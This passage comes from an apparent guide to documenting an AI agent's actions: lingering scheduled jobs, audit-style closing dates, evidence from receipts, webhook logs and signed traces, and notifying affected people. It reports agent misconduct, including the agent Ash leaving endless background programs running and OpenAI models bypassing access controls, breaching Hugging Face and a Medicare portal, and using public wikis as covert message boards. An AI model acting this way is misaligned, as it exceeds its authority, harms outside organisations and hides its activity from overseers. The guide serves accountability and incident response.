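If the firm later withdraws the agent's access, what happens next depends on how it does so and where the job runs.

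| What changes | What happens to the job |
|---|---|
| An organisation's owner switches off Claude's cloud tasks | Every member's cloud tasks stop, including useful ones |
| The owner's Claude subscription pauses | The job goes on hold until someone turns it back on |
| A Claude task that works on code loses its GitHub connection | It skips runs for up to 72 hours, then turns off unless someone reconnects it |
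| Someone archives or deletes the chat behind a ChatGPT task | The task may pause |
| The agent loses its login, but the job runs in another system | The job may carry on |

The last row is the most dangerous for a manifest because the manager is likely to assume that a dismissed agent has stopped working. *Agents of Chaos* shows how such jobs can begin. After the agent Ash had started the two endless background programs on its owner's server, the person testing it asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that would be hard to stop later. It then left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version. Blocking Ash from the chat service would not by itself have stopped them. Similarly, if an agent sets up the weekly report in the helpdesk's own scheduler, the helpdesk can keep sending it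 after the agent's account is gone.

Permission can also lapse while the job continues. Ding and colleagues point out that an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today, and that an access token can remain valid after the consent behind it has ended. Only 72 of the 435 works they coded deal with authority, and they found almost none on expiring a token when its authority ends. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by not counting a stored instruction as the user's approval for actions during a run. But on its cloud, a second model normally decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise wait for a person. An action in November might therefore go ahead without anyone asking the manager, even though the manager's request in March doesn't count as consent to it.

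### Listing what is still to come

The author can find most future actions in three steps.

1. List every future action with its next run, end date, owner and way to stop it. ChatGPT's Scheduled tab shows which tasks are active or paused and when each runs next, and Claude Code can list its tasks on request. One product may have several lists. For example, OpenAI's programming tool Codex keeps its automations separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks. A personal data export from ChatGPT leaves scheduled tasks out, so it can't replace the list. For a conditional job, write the condition where the next run would go.
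2. Search for timers that the agent did not knowingly create. Compare each scheduler's list with a copy from before the task. Search the mailbox for words such as "trial", "renews" and "expires", and look up the retention period of anything the agent deleted. If the agent could run commands on a computer, check that computer for background programs.
3. Set a date for a second look. The day after a recurring job's first run is a good choice, because the author can then see what went out and to whom. Later looks should come just before a deadline, while someone can still act on what they find.

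Instructions for stopping a job are worth testing. In Claude Code, pressing Escape while a self-paced loop is waiting for its next run ends the loop, but it doesn't affect tasks that the user scheduled by asking Claude. If the instructions for one of those tasks said "press Escape", anyone who followed them would leave the task running.

Suppose the search turns up a line in the projector shop's confirmation email. The order started a free trial of the shop's delivery service, which costs €9 a month from 1 April. Returning the projector didn't cancel it, and over a year it would cost €108, more than seven times the €15 return fee. Suppose also that the firm's bank gives 18 July as the last day to dispute that fee. The list on 21 March then reads:

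| Future event | Next date | End date | Owner | How to stop it or act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly report | 23 March | None | Manager | Delete it in the scheduler |
| Delivery trial becomes a subscription | 1 April | None | Manager | Cancel by 31 March |
| Backup of the 40 files expires | 1 April | 1 April | IT administrator | Copy the files first |
| Consultant's contract ends | 30 April | 30 April | Manager | Remove her address from the report |
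| Time to dispute the return fee runs out | 18 July | 18 July | Manager | Open a dispute by then |

The agent didn't cause the consultant's contract to end, but the date belongs on the list because it changes what the report does.

### How long an auditor keeps looking

Auditors have a similar problem, because a company goes on trading after the last day its accounts cover. The international standard ISA 560 sets out how long they must search for *subsequent events*, and the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, publishes a national version, *ISA (UK) 560 (Updated September 2025)* (2025). Auditors must search actively from the date of the accounts to the date of the audit report, or as near to it as practicable. The search includes asking managers about later events and reading meeting minutes and any newer interim accounts.

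After the date of the audit report, the auditor has no duty to search for new facts. But if the auditor learns of a fact that might have changed the report, they must discuss it with management, decide whether the accounts need amending and ask what management will do. The New Zealand version, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 560* (2011), adds that once the accounts have been issued, this discussion must take place within a reasonable period.

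A manifest's author can follow the same rule by searching until the closing date and then responding only to what people report. The auditor's suggested questions also apply to manifests. One is about items that were based on preliminary or inconclusive data, which in a manifest would be entries such as "No deliveries confirmed by 17:00".

The standard also separates evidence about conditions that existed on the date of the accounts from evidence about conditions that arose later. If the firm discovers on 10 March that a projector order from 2 March was a duplicate, the original line was wrong and the author should correct it. If the firm changes its helpdesk in September, the author should leave the original line, which was right, and add a new, dated entry beside it.

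When a company amends its accounts, the auditor normally has to extend the whole search for later events to the date of a new report. Where the law allows, the FRC lets the auditor instead add a second date that covers only the amendment. A manifest could likewise read "Closed 30 April, except the weekly report, updated 10 September", without anyone having to recheck the projector. The auditor must also review how management informs everyone who received the earlier accounts. Similarly, if the manager forwarded the first manifest to the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper needs the correction too.

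The comparison with company accounts is imperfect because a company usually prepares them every year, so an event that comes too late for one audit can appear in the next. The office task has only one manifest, so anything that continues past the closing date needs an owner who has agreed to watch it.

### A closing date for the office task

ISA 560 ties the end of the search to the date of the audit report but doesn't prescribe a number of days. For a manifest, the known timers can supply the date. If the author waits for every fixed deadline on the list, the closing date *t* is the latest of them:

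t = max(1 April, 30 April, 18 July) = 18 July

The weekly report and the delivery subscription have no last date, so including them would keep the manifest open forever. The manager can cancel the trial before 1 April. The report needs either an end date or a named person to take it over. An end date limits the damage from a forgotten job, as the seven-day expiry does in Claude Code. But it can cut off 12 people who rely on the figures. A reminder to the owner a week before the end date would avoid most of that harm.

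Watching until 18 July can consist of periodic checks. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking every Monday from 23 March to 13 July takes 5 hours and 40 minutes. Checking only on 31 March, 30 April and 17 July takes an hour in total and is just in time for every known deadline. Those three checks can miss an unexpected event between those dates, though the people it affects may report it.

Even the July check is hard to justify. At €30 an hour it costs €10, and it could recover at most the €15 fee, so it is worth doing only if the chance of recovering the fee is above two in three. The manager would do better to decide about the fee now and close the manifest on 30 April. This reasoning doesn't rule out the April check, because the value of a check should include losses to third parties. A leak to the former consultant might never cost the firm anything, but the figures could include clients'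 names or prices.

A longer watch could also catch timers that aren't on the list. Annual subscriptions are the most likely example, because the first sign of one may be a charge 12 months later. If the agent opened any new accounts, setting one extra reminder shortly before the anniversary takes little effort. The reminder doesn't have to delay the closing date, since the author can add a dated amendment if something turns up.

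On 30 April the entry for the report could then read, "The weekly report has run eight times and will run next on 4 May. It runs under the manager's account. The manager removed the consultant today and will renew or delete the job by 31 August."

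## Gathering evidence with receipts, webhook logs and traces

A *receipt* is a record, issued by another system, that a message or request reached a stated point, but it doesn't prove that anything happened after that. When Google Calendar returns "success" to the agent's request to move the client meeting, the firm knows that Google changed the event. It doesn't yet know whether a guest's mail server accepted the notice, whether the guest opened it, or whether she will come on Thursday.

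### Why the best receipt comes from the far end

*END-TO-END ARGUMENTS IN SYSTEM DESIGN* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark), a paper on dividing work between a network and the programs that use it, gives the general reason. It argues that some jobs can only be done completely and correctly with the help of the programs at the two ends. Checks in between can save time but can't replace a check at the end.

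"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives delivery receipts as one example. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a small packet each time it delivered a message to a computer. The network used these packets to control congestion, but they were of little use to the programs that sent the messages, because a computer could receive a request and crash before acting on it. The sending program needed a reply from the receiving program stating whether it had carried out the request.

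"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes a fault at M.I.T., where each link between networks checked the data for damage. Programmers assumed that these checks protected the whole route, but they did not cover data held in a gateway computer's memory. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Over time this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

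The office task could fail in the same way. Suppose the workflow service mixes up two customer numbers while preparing an invoice. The helpdesk's log shows a delivered webhook, the workflow's log shows a completed run, and the accounting program has a valid invoice, but the wrong customer gets the bill. Someone has to compare the invoice with the ticket to find the mistake.

For copying files, Saltzer and colleagues recommend that the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its disk and calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents. The sender then compares this with the original's checksum. Similarly, a manifest's author can open the calendar event after the call and compare its day, time and guest list with the manager's instructions.

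Earlier receipts still help catch failures quickly. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file that takes 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, so checking only at the end would mean many restarts. Similarly, a failure notice on Monday afternoon gives the manager time to phone a guest before Tuesday.

### What each kind of email receipt proves

| Evidence | What it proves | How it can mislead |
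|---|---|---|
| Server acceptance | A mail server took responsibility for the message | Delivery can still fail |
| Delivery status notice | A server reported delivering to the address | The address may be a group, or the message may be in a spam folder |
| Read receipt | A mail program reported that it displayed the message | The recipient may not have read it |
| Tracking image | Some program loaded a picture | The program may have loaded it unasked |
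| Reply | Somebody, or some program, answered | The answer may be automatic or mistaken |

Mail servers exchange messages using rules called SMTP. A server that answers a finished message with code 250 accepts responsibility for it and must deliver it, keep trying, or notify the sender if delivery fails (Klensin, 2008, *SMTP*). The IETF, the internet's standards body, has since approved a revised version of the rules (*Protocol Action*).

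One 250 reply can cover several people, because the sending server should transmit a single copy when several recipients use the same mail server. If that server can deliver to only some of them, it must still reply OK and then email a failure notice. If eight of the weekly report's 12 recipients share a server, one code covers all eight, even if one of their mailboxes no longer exists.

For the first few days, the absence of a failure notice is weak evidence that an email was delivered. Klensin advises servers to keep retrying for at least four to five days, so an email sent on Monday 2 March could come back as undeliverable on Saturday 7 March, two days after the meeting. Mailing lists commonly send failure notices to the list's maintainer, so the firm may never learn that the address of one of the 40 group members no longer works. Servers may also drop suspected junk without telling anyone,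 a practice Klensin calls "extremely dangerous" but accepts in some cases.

The firm may not have the acceptance codes, because Google sends the calendar emails and those codes are in Google's logs. The firm can look up codes only for mail that its own server sends.

SMTP requires a notice only when delivery fails. *SMTP DSN Extension* (Moore, 2003) describes an addition that also lets a sender request a notice of success. Not every server supports it, and a notice for a group address needn't cover the group's members.

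The recipient's copy contains better evidence of the route. Each mail server must add a dated line to the top of the message and leave the earlier lines unchanged. A guest who complains that the update came too late can send the firm those lines, which show where the delay occurred.

A *read receipt* comes from the recipient's mail program. Many programs ask the recipient before sending one, and some never send them, so a missing receipt doesn't prove that the message is unread. A receipt doesn't prove that the recipient read the message either, since an assistant may have opened it.

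A *tracking image* is a picture, often a single invisible pixel, with a web address unique to one recipient. The sender's server logs a request when a program loads the picture. Apple's Mail Privacy Protection can load these images when a message arrives, whether or not anyone opens it, and a company's security scanner may do the same. If 25 of the 51 people use such software, the log could contain 25 "opens" before anyone has read the email. Someone who blocks images can read the email without creating a log entry. A sender who uses tracking images is also monitoring third parties who may not know about it, so it is better to ask for a reply.

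When an agent emails guests about a change of day, a reply is the closest it can get to confirmation that a guest knows. "See you on Thursday" is good evidence that its writer knows the new day, while "Thanks!" is not. An out-of-office message shows only that the mailbox is working, and an AI assistant may answer for a guest who hasn't seen the change. The agent can get better evidence by asking guests to reply with the day they plan to come.

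### What a webhook log records

When the agent closes the support ticket, a webhook starts the workflow that issues an invoice. The helpdesk's log may show whether the webhook arrived, but not whether the workflow then issued the invoice. The payment company Stripe documents a typical log, which marks each event as delivered, pending or failed and shows the receiver's response code and the time of any further attempt.

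"Delivered" means that the receiving server answered with a success code. Stripe tells receivers to send this code before doing any lengthy work, such as marking an invoice as paid in their accounts. If the receiver's accounting program then crashes before updating the invoice, Stripe's log still shows the event as "Delivered" although the invoice remains unpaid in the accounts.

A "failed" status can also be misleading, because a receiver that answers too slowly may still have done the work. If staff process a missed event by hand, Stripe still counts it as undelivered and keeps retrying until the receiver returns a success code.

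Retries can delay an effect until after the agent has finished checking. Stripe retries failed webhooks for up to three days, so one that fails on Monday might cause an invoice on Thursday. Shopify's *Updates to webhook retry mechanism* gives a schedule of eight retries over four hours. Shopify resends the original contents, so a retry could deliver an address that the customer has since corrected. Receivers can compare timestamps to detect outdated contents.

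According to webhookrelay.pages.dev's *webhook retries by provider*, GitHub doesn't retry failed deliveries automatically, but someone can resend them by hand from the "Recent Deliveries" tab. This is a vendor's account, so an author who relies on it should check GitHub's current documentation. The author should also copy the relevant entries early, since the tab shows only recent deliveries.

Webhook evidence can disappear after a week. According to Akamai's *Undelivered events*, one Akamai webhook service stops trying to deliver an event after six attempts and deletes events after seven days. Stripe's event list goes back 30 days, according to its *Manage webhook endpoints*. Staff can resend an event from Stripe's website for 15 days, or with its command-line tool for 30.

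In rare cases, Stripe fails to create an event, so it never appears on the list and nobody can recover it. Stripe sends a separate notice that identifies the affected payment or other item, and recommends looking up that item's current state.

### Repeated deliveries and idempotency keys

A sender who gets no answer can't tell whether the request or the answer was lost, as in the two generals problem, so sending the request again may repeat an action that already succeeded. Klensin tells mail servers to wait at least ten minutes for the final 250 reply, because a server that gives up too early may send a second copy of a message the other server has already accepted.

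Saltzer and colleagues describe a user who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again. The network carries the two logins as different messages, and only the program at the far end can recognise the second as a repeat.

Stripe gives each event an identifier, so a receiver can skip any it has already processed. Stripe occasionally creates two events with different identifiers for the same change. To detect these duplicates, the receiver has to compare the events' types and the items they concern. Timestamps can't identify duplicates, because different events can have the same one. Events may also arrive out of order, so the order of arrival doesn't show which change came first.

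An *idempotency key* is an identifier that stops a service from acting twice on the same request. If an agent repeats a projector order with the same reference number, a shop that uses that number as an idempotency key will return the result of the first order instead of creating another.

This works only if the agent uses the same key for every retry. An agent that rewrites its program after a failure may generate a new key and buy a second projector. The shop also has to store the key, and services usually delete old keys after a while.

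The key can also fail to reach the service. Arslan found this limitation in Janus, his system for recording an agent's decisions before it acts. Janus records a key for each outward action it holds but doesn't forward the key when it passes the call to an MCP tool, so a service that crashes partway through may receive the call twice. An author who finds a key in the firm's log should still check the shop's order history for duplicates.

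### Following a request with a trace

*Distributed tracing* links records from several programs by attaching a shared identifier to their requests. A common way to do this is a line called the traceparent header:

```
traceparent: 00-7c3e9a1f5b2d4e6089ab34cd56ef7012-3a5f9c1d2e4b6078-01
```

| Part | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The format of the header |
| Trace identifier | 7c3e9a1f5b2d4e6089ab34cd56ef7012 | The same for every request in the trace |
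| Parent | 3a5f9c1d2e4b6078 | The step that sent this request |
| Sampling flag | 01 | The sender may have recorded its step |

Suppose the agent sends this header with the call that closes the ticket. The helpdesk records its own step with 3a5f9c1d2e4b6078 as the parent. When the helpdesk calls the workflow service, it keeps the trace identifier but puts its own step's identifier in the parent field. The workflow service does the same when it calls the accounting program. A tracing tool that can read all these records can connect the invoice to the closed ticket.

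Many busy services save only a sample of their traces. If a service saves one in ten, an author who looks up a particular task will usually find nothing. A firm should therefore save every trace in which its agent changes something.

Traces often break at the edge of an organisation. An outside service can ignore the header that carries the trace identifier, or start a new trace. Even if it keeps the identifier, it stores its records in its own system, where the firm can't read them. The firm can at least quote the identifier when it asks the service's support staff for help. Traces also break when a person takes the next step. If a clerk reads a stock report and phones the wholesaler, the call doesn't carry the identifier.

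Suppose a trace has to pass through four outside parties, and each passes the identifier on with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain is visible is:

0.8⁴ = 0.4096, or about 41%

To raise the chance of seeing the whole chain to 90%, each party would have to pass on the identifier about 97.4% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the firm can read everyone's records. If each party that passes on the identifier has only a 50% chance of sharing its records, the chance that a given party does both falls to 40%, and the chance of seeing the whole chain falls to 2.6%.

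Assuming independence may make the estimate too low. If all four parties use the same software, they may all pass on the identifier or all drop it, and the chance that all four pass it on would be closer to 80%.

### How far tracing for agents had got by late 2026

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Some of the approaches it covers use OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting traces, to connect an agent's workflow with its calls to models and tools. Others intercept the agent's outgoing requests at a gateway, which can record calls without changes to the agent's program.

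Wang and colleagues point out that log entries in a shared format don't necessarily mean the same thing. For example, one tool might mark an email "complete" when it joins a queue and another when a mail server accepts it. Wang and colleagues also conclude that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence to answer a given question.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. According to the paper, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

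They also prove that if a log omits information that a rule depends on, no number of entries can show whether the agent followed the rule. In the office task, a log without an approval field can't show whether the manager approved the projector order. So before the agent starts work, the firm should decide what it will need to learn from the log.

### What a signed record adds

An administrator may be able to edit an ordinary log without leaving a sign. Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they prevent or reveal such changes:

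| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Each entry is linked to the previous one, so a change breaks the links after it |
| 3 | A digital signature lets an outsider check the record |

The links at level 2 are *hashes*, short codes calculated from the data. In simplified form, the hash for entry *n* is:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here *H* is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes the projector's price in entry 5, that entry's hash changes, and so do all the later ones. Anyone who has the hashes from before the edit can detect it.

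Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so such records are technically practical. But only two of the approaches they surveyed kept tamper-evident records. Arslan later compared 15 systems and reported that four had a full signed chain. One of the four is his own system, Janus, which has had no other users.

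Janus uses both linked hashes and signatures. Over 72 hours, Arslan repeatedly killed the program that writes Janus's log and found no damage after 81,033 recoveries. In a separate test, a backup copy took over from the main one during writing. One in 40 entries that the system had already acknowledged was missing, yet the remaining log still passed its check. An acknowledgement from Janus therefore didn't guarantee that an entry would survive the loss of the main copy.

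A signed entry can still be false. In one of Arslan's tests with invented loan applications, a model recorded a request for €40,000 as €4,000. Janus's checks used the recorded amount, so they couldn't catch the error. Anyone with the signing key could also write a false history with valid hashes and signatures. A firm can make this harder by sending the latest hash to an outside accountant every evening, because a rewritten log would no longer match it.

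Some software that uses Janus carries out approved actions itself, and Janus can't stop it from carrying out refused ones too. If the software made a payment that Janus had refused, the signed log would show the refusal, and only the payment's own record would show that the money had gone out. The firm should therefore check even a signed log against its bank statement.

### The best evidence for the office task

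The table assumes that the helpdesk and the firm's mail server keep their logs for 30 days, a figure the author should replace with the actual periods. Evidence "expires" when its holder deletes it or when it is too late to act on it.

| Manifest line | Best obtainable evidence | Strength | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved client meeting | The event as the calendar now shows it, and replies that mention Thursday | Strong for the event and for guests who reply; weak for the others | 5 March, the day of the meeting |
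| Closed support ticket | Ticket history, webhook log and any invoice in the accounts | Strong for the status and the invoice; none for what the customer concluded | 1 April for the webhook log |
| Ordered projector | Shop's order page and the card statement | Strong for the order and charges; none for the shop's wholesale orders | 18 July, the last day to dispute the return fee |
| Deleted shared folder | A failed attempt to open the files, the saved list of collaborators and the backup | Strong for the firm's drive; weak for copies elsewhere | 1 April for the backup |
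| Created weekly report | The saved schedule, and the sent emails and mail-server log from the first run | Strong for the schedule and for acceptance by mail servers; weak for whether anyone read the report | 8 April for the log of the 9 March run |

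## Finding and informing the people affected afterwards

Suppose the manager has closed the manifest, and on 12 May the customer whose ticket the agent closed complains about a €90 invoice. She had assumed it was a mistake and ignored it until a reminder arrived. The firm now has to find out whether the agent's work led to the invoice and whether anyone else got one.

### Searching from both ends

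One way to find the people affected is to start from the agent's log and list everyone each call could have reached. Another is to start from complaints and list who noticed what, when, and any number or message they can quote. Both lists will have gaps, because the log records a mailing group of 40 people as one address, for example, and most people who lose a little time never complain.

The customer's complaint includes an invoice number. The firm's accounts link that invoice to her ticket, and the ticket's history shows that the agent closed it on 2 March, a minute before the invoice went out. The webhook log that could have confirmed the connection expired on 1 April, so the match depends on the ticket number and the times. The author can then check the agent's log for other tickets the agent closed. If there were 30 in total, the 29 customers who didn't complain might have received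 invoices too.

| Where the effect appears | What it may mean | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Log and complaint | The agent's call probably caused it | Look for others the same call or rule could have reached |
| Log only | Nobody noticed, nobody complained or nothing happened | Ask the people on the list |
| Complaint only | The log has a gap, or somebody else acted | Check other agents' logs and ask colleagues |

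### OpenAI's review of its own agents

In the largest case so far, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then began looking for other outsiders affected during training and testing, when its agents had bypassed access controls on some websites and used others as message boards.

Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records. A broad search picks out possible cases, three rounds of AI review narrow them down, and human investigators examine those that remain. The computing costs over half a million dollars a day. At that rate, a month of computing costs about $15 million, or roughly $150,000 for each of the 100 or so organisations notified by 26 September.

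OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. It also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the data involved was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't prove that a model hacked the organisation or saw private data, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) points out. The figure of 100 counts the organisations notified, so there could be far fewer break-ins and far more people affected.

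Some of the agents' actions affected individuals. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents also sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI was removing user images from hosting sites. The users probably didn't know their images were there, so OpenAI would not have found these users by waiting for complaints.

OpenAI expects the review to take months because of its scale, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company also concedes that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Its first interpretation of the Hugging Face break-in may also have slowed the company down. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially saw the break-in mainly as a security issue,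 and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. A search for security breaches alone could easily miss unwanted posts on a public wiki.

### The Medicare portal

While researching medical spending, one of the agents obtained non-public data from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

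| Period in 2026 | What happened to the news | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by the end of this period | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had a record but had not told Services Australia, the agency responsible | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 11 September | OpenAI's email lay unnoticed in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Almost 36 hours |
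| 11 to 15 September | The agency checked the report and confirmed the vulnerability | 4 days |
| 15 to 19 September | The news reached the Prime Minister's office | 4 days |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the event. The size of the search may explain the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when the company already had a record of the case. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

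Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a general inbox, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*. The government services minister, Katy Gallagher, said officials understood everything the agent had done only after a technical briefing on 22 September. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports must be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's did not meet those requirements. These criticisms are fair, although the government itself took nine days after the email to inform the Prime Minister's office.

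The government confirmed that the agent had not compromised any personal information. But the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, so the researchers and academics who used the portal presumably had to change how they worked. OpenAI can't identify those people from its logs, and a notice to the agency reaches them only if the agency passes it on.

The case also shows that two records of one event can give different dates. Albanese dated the access to 18 June, while Information Age puts it at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. When it was 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, it was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco, so both dates may be right. An author should convert all times to one time zone before comparing a complaint with a log.

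### A wiki moderator's clean-up

The agents used a German programming wiki as one of their message boards. TechSpot reports that a moderator started deleting their pages in alphabetical order, and that a backup page then appeared with a name near the end of the alphabet. Such wikis usually depend on volunteers, so the moderator's work was probably unpaid. OpenAI might be able to tell from its logs how many pages its agents created, but someone would have to ask the moderator how long the clean-up took.

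Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki case and confirmed it only after Reuters published a story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six sets of outside investigators later found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used to communicate. Some were obscure wikis up to two decades old and may have had no obvious person to notify.

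OpenAI may have found some of these sites and not yet announced them, as apparently happened with the first wiki. OpenAI says it notifies people on a rolling basis, starting with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a site. Even so, the moderator had to deal with the pages without an explanation that some people at OpenAI could apparently have given.

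The outside investigators could find these sites because the messages were on public pages. The same method would probably not have found the access to the Medicare portal, because the evidence was in private logs. Searching both public pages and private logs covers more cases, and the overlap between the results can help estimate how many cases both searches missed.

Members of the US Congress wanted more of the evidence. Casar (2026) called OpenAI's answers to his questions "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he requested. Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the activity was wider than OpenAI had previously disclosed, and was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Publishing raw logs could expose the affected organisations' weaknesses or private data, much as Gaskell's logs exposed other reporters' emails. OpenAI could avoid most of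 that risk by giving independent auditors full access to the logs and giving each affected organisation the entries about itself.

### Effects without a way to object

The 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo studied rarely explain how someone in the moderator's position could respond, although 30 clearly show effects on third parties and another 15 partly show them. A coder marked each feature as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. The sample deliberately favoured documents with enough technical detail to examine, so it doesn't represent all agents.

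A way to object counted as "present" if a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review didn't qualify. One document met this standard, 28 met it partly, 31 were unclear and three showed that there was no way to object.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that documents that acknowledge third-party effects rarely provide notice or an *action identifier* (a reference that an outsider can quote to locate the action). They did not code for either feature, so "rarely" is their judgement, not a count. They also note that complaint procedures may be in terms of service or support processes, which their sample of mostly research papers would largely miss.

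The recommendation is that an affected person should be able to learn which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction, without access to the agent's full log. The organisation should also keep the evidence long enough for people to discover the effect. In the office task, webhook logs were kept for 30 days, which was too short for a customer who complained after ten weeks.

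### Why a recipient can't tell whose agent acted

The guests in the office task know whom to ask because the calendar notice shows the manager's name, even if it doesn't mention an agent. An agent that fills in a website's form or posts from a new account may leave only a username and a network address, and the address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. For example, the operator of the account that attacked Scott Shambaugh was unknown until that person came forward.

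Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is split between two parties. The affected service can see what the agent did there, and the vendor hosting the language model can see the agent's calls to the model and the account behind them, but neither can see the other's evidence. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems while OpenAI was separately investigating odd behaviour in its own test. The two companies identified the source only when their investigations connected.

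Chocron and colleagues propose planting a *canary*, a distinctive signal that will turn up in the vendor's logs if the agent reads it. The process has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary in something the agent is likely to read. It might be a reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent reads the message.
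3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the vendor.
4. The vendor searches its logs for that window and identifies the matching session and account.

An operator who wants to avoid detection could have software remove or reword the code before the model receives it. For these cases, the researchers use *semantic canaries*, which consist of features the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject and layout, so removing them should make the agent perform worse.

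Any single feature appears in many sessions, so the authorised body has to combine several. Suppose it secretly picks three of 20 possible features, which gives 1,140 combinations. If every session in the logs contained a random three of the 20, about 88 of 100,000 sessions would match by chance. In a time window with only 1,000 sessions, the expected number of chance matches falls below one.

In tests with communication, web and cyber agents, Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator wasn't trying to evade them. They also report that semantic canaries survived rewording and that searching the logs is practical for a large vendor.

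The method is less useful for effects discovered late, because the agent must still be active. An agent that changed a page in June and never returned won't read a canary planted in September, though distinctive text that was already on the page might serve instead if the vendor still has the logs. The method also depends on the vendor to keep logs and answer honestly, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. A successful search identifies only an account, and learning who owns it may require a legal process.

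If a firm is willing to be identified, its agent can more simply add a line to each message with the firm's name, a contact address and an action identifier, and the manifest can list the same identifier.

### What a useful notice contains

OpenAI's email to Services Australia included some of what the agency needed. OpenAI described what the model had read and the test file it had created, reported no evidence of access to patient-level records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented the email as a report of a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for such reports. A reader could easily have taken it for a warning about a weakness and missed that an agent had already used it.

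Recipients also need to know what happens next. According to PYMNTS, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said incident notifications must be detailed enough to explain what the company intends to do.

In the version of the office task where the agent closed 30 tickets, the firm could send this notice to a customer who has not complained:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent working for us closed your support ticket, number 2214, before we had fixed the problem. Our software then issued you an invoice for €90. |
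| When | 2 March 2026, 14:20, Central European Time |
| What we don't know | Whether you have paid, and whether your own software reacted to the closed ticket |
| How to check | Look for an invoice that quotes ticket 2214, and for any automatic payment after 2 March. |
| What we are doing | We have reopened the ticket and will cancel the invoice, or refund it if you have paid, by 15 May. |
| Whom to contact | Maria Lind, helpdesk manager, on the number below. Please quote reference A-2214. |

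The notice leaves out the other 29 customers and the agent's full log because this customer needs neither. If personal data is involved, the law may require more, as GDPR can after an erasure.

"We found no evidence of" is weaker than "it did not happen", and its value depends on where the sender looked. If the firm checked the accounts but not the workflow service, the notice should make that clear.

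### An early notice or a fuller one

An early notice lets people limit the damage and save evidence before it expires. A recipient that keeps logs for 30 days but is notified after 83 has to rely on the sender's account. But an early notice may be wrong, and checking it takes work. Analysts at Services Australia worked overnight to investigate OpenAI's report. An organisation that receives many false alarms may start to ignore notices.

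A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the effect is real, *d* the recipient's loss for each week of delay, *w* the number of weeks a fuller notice would take, and *c* the recipient's cost of checking a false alarm. Writing early is better for the recipient if:

p × d × w > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as:

p > c/(c + dw)

If a false alarm costs €50 of staff time, each week of delay costs €50 and the fuller notice would take four weeks, the firm should write now when the chance that the customer was affected is above 50/250, or 20%. The loss may also jump on a particular day, such as when a payment goes out or a log expires, and the notice should arrive before then.

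Delaying a notice mainly hurts the recipient, while sending it early can embarrass the sender, so a firm that considers only its own interests will tend to wait too long.

The firm can often send a short first notice as soon as it has a credible case, with the known facts, one thing for the recipient to check and a date for the next update. A fuller notice can follow and correct any mistakes in the first. The first notice should go to a named person and ask for a reply, because a message in a general inbox may go unread. If no reply comes by the next working day, someone should phone.

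## Writing the statement of coverage and blind spots

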